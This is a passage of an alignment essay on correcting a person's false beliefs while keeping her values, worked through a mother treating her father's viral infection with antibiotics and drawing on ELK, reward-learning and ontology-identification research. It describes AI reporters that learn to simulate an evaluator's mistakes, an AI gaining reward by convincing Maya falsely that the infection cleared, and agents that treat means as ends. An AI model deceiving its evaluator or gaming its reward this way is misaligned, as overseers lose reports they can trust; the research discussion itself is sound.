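Maya would want the assistant to withhold the drug if q is above two-thirds and to give it if q is below that. The table above used only her current figure of 0.9, but Demski's helper also considers how she would respond to what it knows. The helper gives her the useless drug only if she doesn't trust the helper much and the evidence wouldn't persuade her.

A commenter on the post gave a lottery as a counterexample. If the AI knows the winning numbers and has no chance to explain how, the commenter argued, it should surely buy the ticket, even though its owner would consider it a waste of money. Demski answered that if the owner thinks the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets are reliable, she will approve of the purchase and the AI will make it. If she has good reason to think those beliefs are unreliable, he said, she will not want the AI to act on them.

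A person may also distrust an AI that is in fact right. The commenter would have been happy with an AI that had true beliefs and the right utilities, even if it could not justify them to anyone. Demski replied that people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably shut it down. Both seem partly right. Demski's argument is convincing about what Maya could reasonably authorize in advance, but the antibiotic still would not work.

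He also concedes that real people's probabilities are probably incoherent, so the AI would still have to decide which of Maya's beliefs to count as hers. He later proposed using the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which is no longer the person's actual model.

Demski has another reason for keeping Maya's beliefs and values together. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that one can change a rational agent's probabilities and offset the change in her utilities, leaving all her choices the same. If Maya seems to ignore evidence that vital heat isn't real, she may be almost certain that it is real, or she may care very little about what happens if it isn't. Her choices fit both descriptions, but only the first includes a factual error to correct. The commenter replied that the difference still seems real, because new information changes people's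 beliefs and, ideally, not their values. The ambiguity is also much less troubling in the antibiotic case, since hardly anyone would say Maya only cares about worlds where antibiotics kill viruses.

### The objection to paternalism

Moral philosophers give a separate reason for acting on a person's own judgement, which is that the decision belongs to her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may compel a competent adult to do something merely for her own good. Seana Shiffrin's 2000 account of paternalism also covers acts that involve no compulsion. On her view, you treat someone paternalistically if you substitute your judgement for hers, on a matter legitimately hers to control, because you think yours is better. An assistant fits this description if Maya asks it for help and it silently uses its own probabilities in place of hers, even if its probabilities are correct.

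But the same literature includes exceptions for factual mistakes. Mill imagined a man starting to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the official should warn him and let him decide. Joel Feinberg built on this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), arguing that a choice made in ignorance of important facts may not be voluntary enough to deserve full protection.

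So the anti-paternalist objection counts against hiding a correction from Maya or overruling her values. It counts much less against telling her that antibiotics don't work on viruses, which the assistant has time to do. Maya also has a weaker claim to decide than the man on the bridge, because her father would be the one taking the drug.

### Values in the way she divides up possibilities

Maya's variables may matter as much as her probabilities. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still divides her days at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still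 values parts of her old life, and that these values survive in how she divides up her options.

One could reply that such divisions only reflect a person's values and add nothing to them. Aronowitz considers robots built for hedge mazes. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to get out needs just a floor plan. The designer can use each robot's goal to work out how it should divide up the maze, by weighing the quality of the plans each division leads to against the effort of using it. If people worked like this, an AI could discard Maya's variables without loss, since it could rebuild any useful distinctions from her explicit values.

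Aronowitz argues that people don't work like this, because their divisions also come from language, culture and habit. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Because divisions are stored in long-term memory and would take a lot of effort to revise every time a value changed, they can hold information about what a person cares about that her explicit values lack. The evidence for this last claim is indirect, and Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether abandoned values survive in people's divisions.

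If she is right, an AI that translates only explicit values can delete other values without detecting the loss. Suppose Maya sorts her father's food, baths and bedding into "warming" and "cooling" to keep track of whether he is comfortable. An AI that sorted the same things by their effect on his viral count could respect every value she had stated and still never consider his comfort, which she would have asked about first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related argument that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values.

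Keeping a person's divisions can also work against that person. In Aronowitz's example, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He knows that a visible coating does far more to protect birds, but he chooses between single and double panes because he never frames the choice in terms of coatings. Aronowitz would call both Masha and someone who consistently chose as Hamza does ambivalent. Either of them could become consistent by changing the divisions or the explicit values. So Aronowitz's argument shows that removing Masha's old divisions settles something she has not settled, but not that an AI should preserve them.

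Aronowitz's argument also can't simply be added to Demski's. His is about an ideal Bayesian, whereas she says that hers does not apply to ideal agents, because it depends on limits of memory and computation. Her argument also gives no reason to prefer the actual model to the fact-corrected model, which keeps all of Maya's variables.

### When "cleared" comes to mean "Maya thinks it has cleared"

The useless drug is not the worst result of keeping Maya's false mechanism. It can also change what her words refer to.

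Suppose Maya never has her father tested and nothing she sees contradicts her expectations. She will then come to believe that the infection has cleared with probability 0.9 if he takes the antibiotic and 0.3 if he doesn't. The AI's finer model includes Maya, so it can represent this belief as well as the virus. Let the abstraction map send every state in which she believes the infection has cleared to "infection cleared". The route through the finer model and the route through her model then both give 0.9 under the antibiotic and 0.3 under rest and the fever reducer. The consistency condition holds exactly, while the map to real clearance is off by 0.5 on the antibiotic.

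An AI that insists on fidelity to Maya's mechanisms will therefore prefer the wrong map. The pulse-digit map also passed the test, but nobody would adopt it by accident. Her impression is a much more natural candidate because it is a single, simple variable that is normally related to the infection, and she would agree with every report based on it. Mapping her concepts to her impressions even gives vital heat a referent, which is her impression of her father's vital heat.

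The AI would also score higher if it could convince Maya, without giving any drug, that the infection had cleared and that vital heat was in balance. It would then get all 15 points, compared with 9.5 for giving the antibiotic.

The AI in Wentworth's example makes the same mistake on a larger scale when it concludes from a person's rankings of pictures that she prefers genocides to go unreported. In *The Pointers Problem* he attributes this to not distinguishing her estimate of her utility from its real value. He considers having her rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. That would work if she could foresee all the consequences, if her model predicted them accurately and if the actions fitted into her model at all. Maya's prediction fails the second condition, so she would rank the antibiotic first. As an example of how the third could fail, Wentworth notes that premodern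 thinkers' models might have had no place for genetic engineering.

### Human simulators and direct translators

Earlier work in AI alignment discusses the map to a person's impression. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The AI's model must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict the video. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from what the AI's model represents.

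They contrasted two reporters. The direct translator reports what the person should believe about each variable in her model, given what the AI's model implies. The human simulator predicts what she would believe if she saw the video and the actions. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the contest that followed, describes the human simulator as a map that translates the observations correctly and then infers everything else the way the person would. For Maya, it would correctly translate the drug and the thermometer reading, and then apply her rule that antibiotics cure infections.

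If people train the reporter only on cases they understand, the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers. If the people make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened.

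In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model the reporter, its evaluator and their environment in one causal diagram. The reporter earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the reporter can learn to predict, every reporter that performs optimally under all changes of circumstances is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

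The reason is clear if Maya is the evaluator. If she knows only which drug a patient with a virus took, her best guess is "cleared" for patients on the antibiotic and "not cleared" for the rest. The honest answer is "not cleared" for all of them because the true chance of clearing the virus is 0.4, so an honest reporter would lose the reward for every patient on the antibiotic.

A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Maya might grade only cases of bacterial infection, where her faith in antibiotics is justified. The honest reporter and the simulator would then earn the same rewards, and a training method that does not favor one equally capable reporter over another may produce either. Friedl and colleagues assume that the person and the AI use the same variables, so their results do not cover the further difficulty posed by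 vital heat.

The second theorem leaves room for methods that look for the truth inside the model instead of relying on its answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods. Some used no labels, and others learned from easy questions with known answers. In one test, the language model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were true. Most methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent in the model, so they tended to sort the political statements by their leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. These two tests used Llama 3.1 8B,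 a small model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) had more success by describing the evaluator to the model during training. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Each prompt included the evaluator's suggestibility level, which was given as 0% in the final test, a level the model had never trained on. Models trained without these descriptions accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 21.6% for models trained with them. With shuffled descriptions the rate was 47.6%, so the improvement depended on the content of the descriptions.

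In effect, the method trains a simulator of many evaluators and then has it simulate a better one. It worked well in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model kept its original tendency to agree. To use it with Maya, someone would have to describe how unreliable she is about antibiotics, which means they would already have to know about her error.

### Where the actual model is the right target

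Some tasks, such as predicting what Maya will do, require her model exactly as it is. Using her actual beliefs, the assistant can predict that she will try to give her father the antibiotic, so it can check beforehand whether he is allergic to it. If it used corrected beliefs, it would expect her to let him rest.

Another is explaining something to her. If the assistant tells Maya only that rest is best, she may think it doesn't care whether her father recovers. The assistant has to start from her belief that the antibiotic would cure him. Language models can have difficulty separating a person's belief from the facts. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that when a user states a false belief and asks a model to confirm that the user holds it, the model may instead check whether the belief is true and override what the user said. Adding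 one instruction made the models more accurate.

The assistant also needs Maya's world model to interpret her instructions. If she asks for "the medicine that clears infections", she means the antibiotic. If the assistant looked for something that does clear this infection, it would find nothing. If she asks for something to restore her father's vital heat, she may mean the broth and blankets her family has always used. Her beliefs are the best guide to what she is asking for, but the assistant can still tell her, before fetching the antibiotic, that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

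## Correcting the facts and keeping the values

The assistant aims at the fact-corrected model by scoring Maya's options again with her own values and the true chances. With vital heat set aside, every option has a 0.4 chance of earning the 10 points for clearing the infection, or 4 expected points. Rest loses no points and scores 4, the fever reducer scores 3 and the antibiotic scores 2, so the assistant lets her father rest.

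It matters which of her values the assistant keeps. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, distinguishes what an outcome is worth to someone in itself from what it is worth to her overall:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the things x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the value she expects from x, according to her model. For Maya, giving the antibiotic has an intrinsic value of −2. Its impact on clearance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6, so its overall value is 4. With the true probabilities, the impact is 10 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 and the overall value falls to −2.

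An assistant that kept the 4 would still favour the antibiotic, however much medicine it knew. The assistant has to keep r and recompute V instead. But people's choices mostly reflect V, so r is easy to get wrong. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. An observer who concludes that she finds vaccination itself rewarding is wrong, and can't predict that she would see no point in it if she were already immune.

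### Recovering goals from choices made on false beliefs

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show how a learner could recover r from someone whose beliefs are wrong. The person watches pairs of short clips of an AI at work and says which clip in each pair she prefers. Each clip, or partial trajectory, is a finite sequence of states and actions.

In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure quickly and loses 1 point for each step. In clip A, it loses 1 point and moves towards the left edge. In clip B, it loses 2 points and makes more progress towards the treasure. The person prefers A because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. The learner's inference from this preference depends on its model of how she scores clips.

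| Score | Formula | What the learner infers from her choice of A |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | A had the better rewards |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] | Going left was a good move, so there must be a reward there |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(final state) | She may expect things to go well from the left edge |

The partial return adds up the rewards within the clip and leaves out what might follow. It wrongly predicts that even someone who knows the grid has edges will choose A. The cumulative advantage adds up how far the value of each action taken, Q, fell short of the value of the best action available, V. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes that she knows it too, can explain her choice only by inferring a reward on the left that does not exist.

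The bootstrapped return adds the person's estimate, V, of what will happen after the clip ends, which may be wrong. The learner fits the reward r and V together, and the person's mistake about the edges ends up in V. The learner can then discard V and plan with r and the true layout.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function ranks whole infinite futures, and gambles over them, as the person does. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it to the one she imagines following the other. She can imagine any policy and any transition probabilities, true or false, as long as the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Some pair (r, V) then reproduces all her choices between clips, and in every such pair, r ranks whole futures as she does.

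The proof works because her beliefs have a very limited effect on r. The recovered reward can be her true reward minus the average reward per step she expects in the long run. That average depends on her beliefs, but subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change which future is better. The amount is the same everywhere only because she thinks the starting point eventually stops mattering. The theorem therefore excludes someone who thinks one choice could permanently decide whether her father is healthy or disabled.

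The researchers tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew about the walls, and the other believed the grid wrapped around, so she valued all the corners highly. From about 15,000 choices between very short clips, the learner recovered the shared goal from either person with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the researchers multiplied V by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations then had more influence on the choices.

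It sped up again when both clips in each pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The same method should work with Maya. An assistant could describe two weeks that both end with her father well, one in which she gave him the antibiotic and one in which he rested. Her beliefs about what antibiotics do no longer matter, because the descriptions already include the result. If she prefers the week of rest, the assistant learns that she doesn't like giving antibiotics for its own sake, which it could not learn by watching her choose a treatment.

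The guarantee depends on how people choose. If the person ignores the future, the method still works, because the learner can set V to zero. But if she judges each action by how far it fell short of what she wrongly believes was best, all three learners can infer the wrong goals, even from unlimited data. Marklund and Van Roy cite earlier experiments in which learned rewards reflected what people expected to happen next. This suggests that people look ahead, but it doesn't show which of the two forward-looking scores they use.

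They also assume that the person's rewards depend on states she can observe. Maya cannot see whether a virus has gone, so each week's description would have to include a test result she trusts.

### When the learner takes a means for an end

No real learner will separate r from V perfectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small failure can be enough to ruin the result. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

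r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V.

At β = 0 the learner has the person's ends exactly right, while at β = 1 it treats the value of what each state leads to as that state's intrinsic value.

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the terminal state a large number M. The AI can move or stay. From the common state, an attempt to move reaches the instrumental state only with a small probability ε. A move from the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, and from there the AI goes back to the common state. The AI should always try to move, since it gets M after each reward of −1. The worst policy is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which gives an average reward of −1.

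With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, always moving earns about 0.97 per step. The instrumental state is bad in itself but very useful, and its V is about 97 points above that of the common state. If β is 0.05, r̂ for the instrumental state is about 3.9. Under r̂, staying there earns 3.9 per step, while moving on earns only about 1 because every visit to the terminal state means a long wait in the common one. The AI therefore stays and gets the worst possible result. Any β above about 0.02 leads to this outcome.

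Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example, any degree of conflation, however small, leaves the AI with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show that a standard way of learning rewards can produce complete conflation. If people choose by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes partial return, and the clips are single steps from a shared starting state, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, given enough data.

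Something similar has happened in practice with AI agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agents had learned their rewards from human feedback, and they climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands obsessively. Human therapists ask these patients to hold off washing for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value short delays for their own sake might ask for them indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming.

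They expect trouble where the real goal can be reached only rarely and a useful but unrewarding step can be repeated often. Maya's single choice is much less risky. If the assistant mixed her overall value of 4 for giving the antibiotic into her intrinsic value of −2, β would have to exceed one-third before the antibiotic beat rest. The risk would be greater for an assistant that looked after her father for years, because it could give him medicine every day, while he can recover only once from each illness.

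Their theorem covers only the one example, and they doubt that real conflation will often be an exact mixture of r and V. They leave a general result to future work. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that separating means from ends nearly correctly leads to nearly correct behaviour.

### Correcting what a person believes she is rating

The clip method learns V as an unknown. Another approach is to model the person's mistaken beliefs directly and use them to interpret her feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré assume that a person judges what an AI does by its features, such as how safe or simple a piece of code is. Each feature has a true strength and a strength that she believes it has. She also gives each feature a weight, which represents how much she cares about it. Then

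her rating = Σ believed strength × weight,

true worth = Σ true strength × weight.

The learner uses the first equation to work out the weights and puts them into the second.

For example, suppose Maya rates the treatment of two patients with viral infections and never sees their test results. She thinks the patient who took an antibiotic has a 0.9 chance of having recovered, and the one who rested has a 0.3 chance. She rates the first treatment 7 and the second 3. If c is the weight she puts on recovery and a is the weight she puts on giving the antibiotic, then 0.9c + a = 7 and 0.3c = 3, so c = 10 and a = −2. These weights are her real values. The true chance of recovery is 0.4 with either treatment, so the corrected ratings are 2 for the antibiotic and 4 for rest.

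An assistant that assumed she was well informed would instead solve 0.4c + a = 7 and 0.4c = 3. It would get c = 7.5 and a = 4, and keep recommending the antibiotic.

The ratings may not determine the weights. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as every change to the weights that would alter the true worth of something without altering any rating she gave. The ambiguity disappears if the true strengths in every possible case are a weighted sum of the strengths she believed were present in the cases she rated. So she can misjudge individual cases, provided that her beliefs across them are varied enough.

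One example is a programmer who rates code and misses a security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any sample, her ratings are consistent with either a positive or a negative weight on flaws, so an AI trained on them might add flaws on purpose. If she spots a flaw in just one other sample, her rating of that sample determines the weight, even though she still misses the flaw in the first.

All this assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person believes. Lang and Forré relax this assumption with "covering" models. One model of her beliefs covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the other allows. A covering model need not use her features and may leave more ambiguity than the true model. But if it leaves none, the learner can use it instead of the true model and still recover what she values.

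They suggest building a covering model from a large AI model trained on broad data. Its internal representation of a case would supply the true strengths. A second version, altered to represent cases as the person understands them, would supply the believed strengths. The learner would use her ratings to fit weights to the believed strengths, then apply the same weights to the true ones. To get the second version, one could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, train it further, or use a copy from earlier in its training, when it had learned less.

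Lang and Forré call this step speculative, because a model that imitates a person's answers may not represent things internally as that person does. An earlier copy would certainly make mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to match Maya's. Their theory also requires values to be linear in the features and the covering to be exact. They have not tested the proposal, so for now it is more useful as an account of the information a learner needs than as a method.

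### Letting her own prior make the correction

In both of these approaches, someone other than Maya supplies the facts. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a construction in which the correction comes from Maya's own way of learning. Kosoy argues that a person's model of the world isn't fixed, so it is best to treat it as a prior that the person would update on evidence.

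The construction begins with an ontological model, which contains the states the person cares about and a reward for each. It deliberately gives only a range of probabilities for how one state leads to another. Each hypothesis in her prior fills in the details, possibly with many more states, and includes a map from its states back to those of the ontological model. The map must be consistent with how the states change over time. To find the reward of a detailed state, the AI maps it back and looks up the reward there. Her values therefore apply under every hypothesis she might come to believe, and nobody has to know in advance which one is true.

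The AI then uses both Maya's utilities and her prior because, as Demski argued, she would want it to. Kosoy says the AI can do better than Maya, even if it starts from the same prior and she already acts sensibly on it, because it can observe and do different things. For example, it can use a programmable computer, so greater intelligence also counts as better equipment.

For Maya, the ontological model might contain "infected" and "cleared" and leave the effect of antibiotics open. Suppose she thinks it is a million times more likely that antibiotics cure 90% of viral infections than that 40% clear with or without treatment. The assistant reads the records of twenty patients with viruses who took antibiotics and finds that eight recovered. That result is about 3.3 million times more likely under the second hypothesis. Updating Maya's own prior on it gives odds of about three to one that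 antibiotics do nothing.

This approach gives Maya reason to accept the result, since she would have reached it herself with the same records and enough patience. But it can correct an error only if she gives the alternative some probability. If she gave it a probability of exactly zero, no number of records would change the assistant's conclusion. Kosoy also leaves some questions open, including what the AI is guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ about the states Maya cares about. The ontological model itself never changes, so the construction works only if Maya's basic categories fit the world.

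### Whether beliefs and values come apart

Everything so far assumes that Maya's beliefs and values are separate. Demski doubts this because of Jeffrey and Bolker's result. In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, he argues that their theory is closer to how people think than the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the standard theory, people rank gambles whose probabilities are given to them, whereas in Jeffrey and Bolker's they rank events using their present beliefs.

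This leaves "wiggle room" between probability and preference, which can change what the assistant should do. Here are two descriptions of Maya, again without vital heat.

| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of clearance with the antibiotic | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Believed chance of clearance with rest | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Value of "antibiotic, cleared" | 8 | 4 |
| Value of "antibiotic, not cleared" | −2 | −0.3 |
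| Value of "rest, cleared" | 10 | 10 |
| Value of "rest, not cleared" | 0 | 0 |

We can get the second description from the first by multiplying the probability of each combination of treatment and result by 12 − U, where U is the combination's value, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. We then replace each U with 2U / (12 − U). In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, both descriptions imply the same preferences.

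If the assistant corrects both chances to 0.4, rest wins by 4 to 2 under the first description and by 4 to 1.4 under the second. But if her father had a different illness, for which antibiotics really did raise the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.6, the two descriptions of the same preferences would lead to opposite advice after the same correction. The antibiotic would win by 4 to 3 under the first description and lose by 2.3 to 3 under the second.

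The advice about the virus doesn't depend on the description. Whether or not the infection clears, Maya would rather her father had not taken the drug. She still prefers the antibiotic to rest, so she must think it changes the odds of the infection clearing. No description that fits these preferences can explain her choice by a correct belief about antibiotics and a liking for them. Once the assistant assumes that the antibiotic doesn't change the odds, rest must be the better option by her values.

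In other cases the assistant needs an extra assumption that the evidence doesn't supply. If a fair coin decided whether her father recovered while resting, the Maya of the second description would put his chance of recovery at one in seven, because she believes that luck turns against her when a lot is at stake. Hardly anyone thinks about coins this way, and it seems reasonable to assume that Maya doesn't. This assumption rules out the second description. Demski's argument therefore doesn't show that beliefs and values are inseparable.

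De Font-Reaulx ends with a harder case. A man values smoking because he falsely believes that it has a negligible effect on his health, and he would not smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

Correcting the facts seems to give a clear answer. Suppose the man values the pleasure of smoking at 3, smoking raises his chance of a serious illness by 0.2, and avoiding the illness is worth 100 to him. Smoking then has an overall value of 3 − 0.2 × 100 = −17, and an AI that aimed at his fact-corrected model would not help him smoke. If avoiding the illness were worth only 10 to him, smoking would have a value of 1 and the AI would help.

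We know from the example that he would stop if he knew, but an assistant would have to find this out. Both versions of the man smoke, and both say that smoking is harmless. Since he thinks his health isn't at stake, he has never had to weigh it against a cigarette. This is the same problem as the programmer's undetected flaw, because the man's choices about smoking don't show how much weight the correction should give his health. His other choices may help. If he wears a seat belt and pays for check-ups, he probably cares a good deal about his health.

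The smoker may also have no settled view about how much pleasure he would give up for a lower risk, and form one only after learning the facts. In that case the assistant can't keep his values and change only his beliefs, since learning the facts would produce the value. Or he may believe that smoking is harmless because he wants to smoke. If so, he might find another excuse when the first one fails. Telling him about the risk would help to distinguish these possibilities, but an assistant that silently corrected his model would never find out which applied.

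### Which errors this step can repair

Correcting facts works best on wrong probabilities and false causal links, and Maya's error about antibiotics involves both. The assistant can correct it without asking what she values, because she already assigns a value to clearing the infection.

The assistant can also add a missing link between things already in her model. Suppose the antibiotic gives one patient in five an upset stomach, Maya doesn't know this, and sparing her father an upset stomach is worth 5 to her. The corrected score for the antibiotic then falls from 2 to 1. If she had never considered side effects, the assistant would have to add a new variable and decide how much she cares about it. It might infer the value from things she does care about, such as her father's comfort, as de Font-Reaulx's formula allows. But if the side effect matters to her in itself, the assistant can't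 work out how much from medical facts.

The procedure also cannot repair a variable that combines things with opposite effects, such as total cholesterol, or one that corresponds to nothing real, such as vital heat. It does not change Maya's intrinsic values either. If she dislikes giving antibiotics only because a rude pharmacist once sold her some, the −2 stays in the calculation, even if she would be embarrassed to learn where it came from.

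## Concepts that match nothing in the better model

If the assistant ignores vital heat, it lets Maya's father rest. But balanced vital heat is worth 5 points to Maya, and the assistant has to decide what, if anything, those points are about.

Suppose Maya judges a person's vital heat by how warm his body is and how much energy he has, which usually went together in the people she has nursed. The fever reducer cools her father, but he also aches less, so he is more likely to sit up and eat. His chance of having energy is 0.8 with the fever reducer and 0.5 without it. His chance of being warm is 0.3 with it and 0.9 without it.

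| Option | Infection minus cost | Vital heat as energy | Vital heat as warmth | Vital heat dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | 2 |
| Fever reducer | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 | 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 | 3 |
| Rest | 4 | 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 | 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 | 4 |

The fever reducer is the better choice if vital heat means energy, and rest is better if it means warmth or if the assistant drops the concept. Maya's model doesn't determine which of these is right, because she has never had to say which sign counts when the two conflict.

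The antibiotic is 2 points worse than rest in all three cases, so the assistant can rule it out without knowing what vital heat is. To choose between the other two, it could try treating the meaning as one more thing it is unsure about. If it gives energy a probability of p and warmth 1 − p, the fever reducer's expected lead over rest is

0.5p − 4(1 − p) = 4.5p − 4,

which is positive only if p is above eight-ninths. This is a cautious way to act, but it assumes that there is a right answer for the assistant to be unsure about.

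### Depression and ghosts

Not every mismatch is as bad as this one. Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that a change in an agent's model can cause several different problems, some harder than others. Sometimes only the level of detail changes, as when physicists moved from atoms to subatomic particles. At other times the goal turns out to be "warrantless", like finding a sister who doesn't exist. Demski gives an example similar to each in his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*.

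His example of a change in detail is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that strongly reinforce one another. The two accounts can fit the same correlations but predict different effects from interventions. If a hidden condition causes both a person's sleeplessness and her low mood, a pill that cures the sleeplessness won't change her mood. If the symptoms cause each other, better sleep should also improve her mood.

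The single variable is simpler for a mind to use, because linking five symptoms directly to each other takes ten links, while linking them to one hidden cause takes only five. But adding the hidden cause also means assuming an extra fact, which could in principle vary while everything else stayed the same. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who warned about this in 1984. He complained that researchers name a statistical factor and then imply that it has a reality of its own, when "verbal ability", for example, is only shorthand for correlations between tests.

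Demski imagines people who want to eliminate depression, and an AI whose model of the world is too detailed for them to hold in their heads but has no variable for depression. He warns that the AI should not adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured. He also warns that it should not use their cruder model, because it would then treat depression badly.

In this case the AI could use a fairly natural map, which counts depression as lifted when most of the linked problems have gone. People might argue about how many is "most", but this would only matter for borderline patients. Every sensible version of the map would count depression as lifted in someone who sleeps well, enjoys her work and has plenty of energy. The candidate maps for vital heat, by contrast, give different answers even for an ordinary man with a fever who has taken a common drug.

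A harder case is Wentworth's question of what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The obvious reply is that the AI doesn't need to do anything, because a variable that no action can affect adds the same amount to the value of every option, so dropping it doesn't change their ranking.

Demski therefore changes the example so that more of your values depend on ghosts. Suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to make the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and that you use this to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. You might keep all these values and drop only the explanation. You might drop everything you had explained by ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and non-ceremonial dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have had anyway and which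 ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI that could predict your reaction might still be wrong to act on it, Demski argues, because you might not trust that reaction yourself. You would want to think about what good reasoning looks like in a world without ghosts, and you might need help to do it. In that case, the AI can't learn what to aim at from the prediction.

One could reply that few values depend on such beliefs, even when people cite the beliefs to explain them. Parents protect their children whether or not they believe in ancestor spirits. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith and still wants to help the poor, now out of common decency. Most of the values in Demski's example would probably also survive the loss of the beliefs, but an AI would have to check each one. Someone may light incense for the ghosts' sake, to fit in with the neighbours, or because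 she likes the smell, and only the first reason depends on believing in ghosts.

### Matching the way two models behave

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a method for finding a map between the old and new models that depends only on their structure, so it needs no judgement about what a concept was for. Both are finite-state models. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent senses something that depends on the new state.

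The map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse. The method searches for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. To test a pair, you can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and compare it with the new model's own prediction. The search minimises

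Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), plus the same terms with the two models exchanged,

where the sum runs over actions. T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' probabilities of moving between states under an action, and A₀ and A₁ are their probabilities of sensing each thing in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

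De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the same end, matched the places next to the ends in the same way, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

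He describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models and takes too much computation for large ones, and the search stopped at several different local optima. The corridor is also an easy case because its right-hand end exists in both models.

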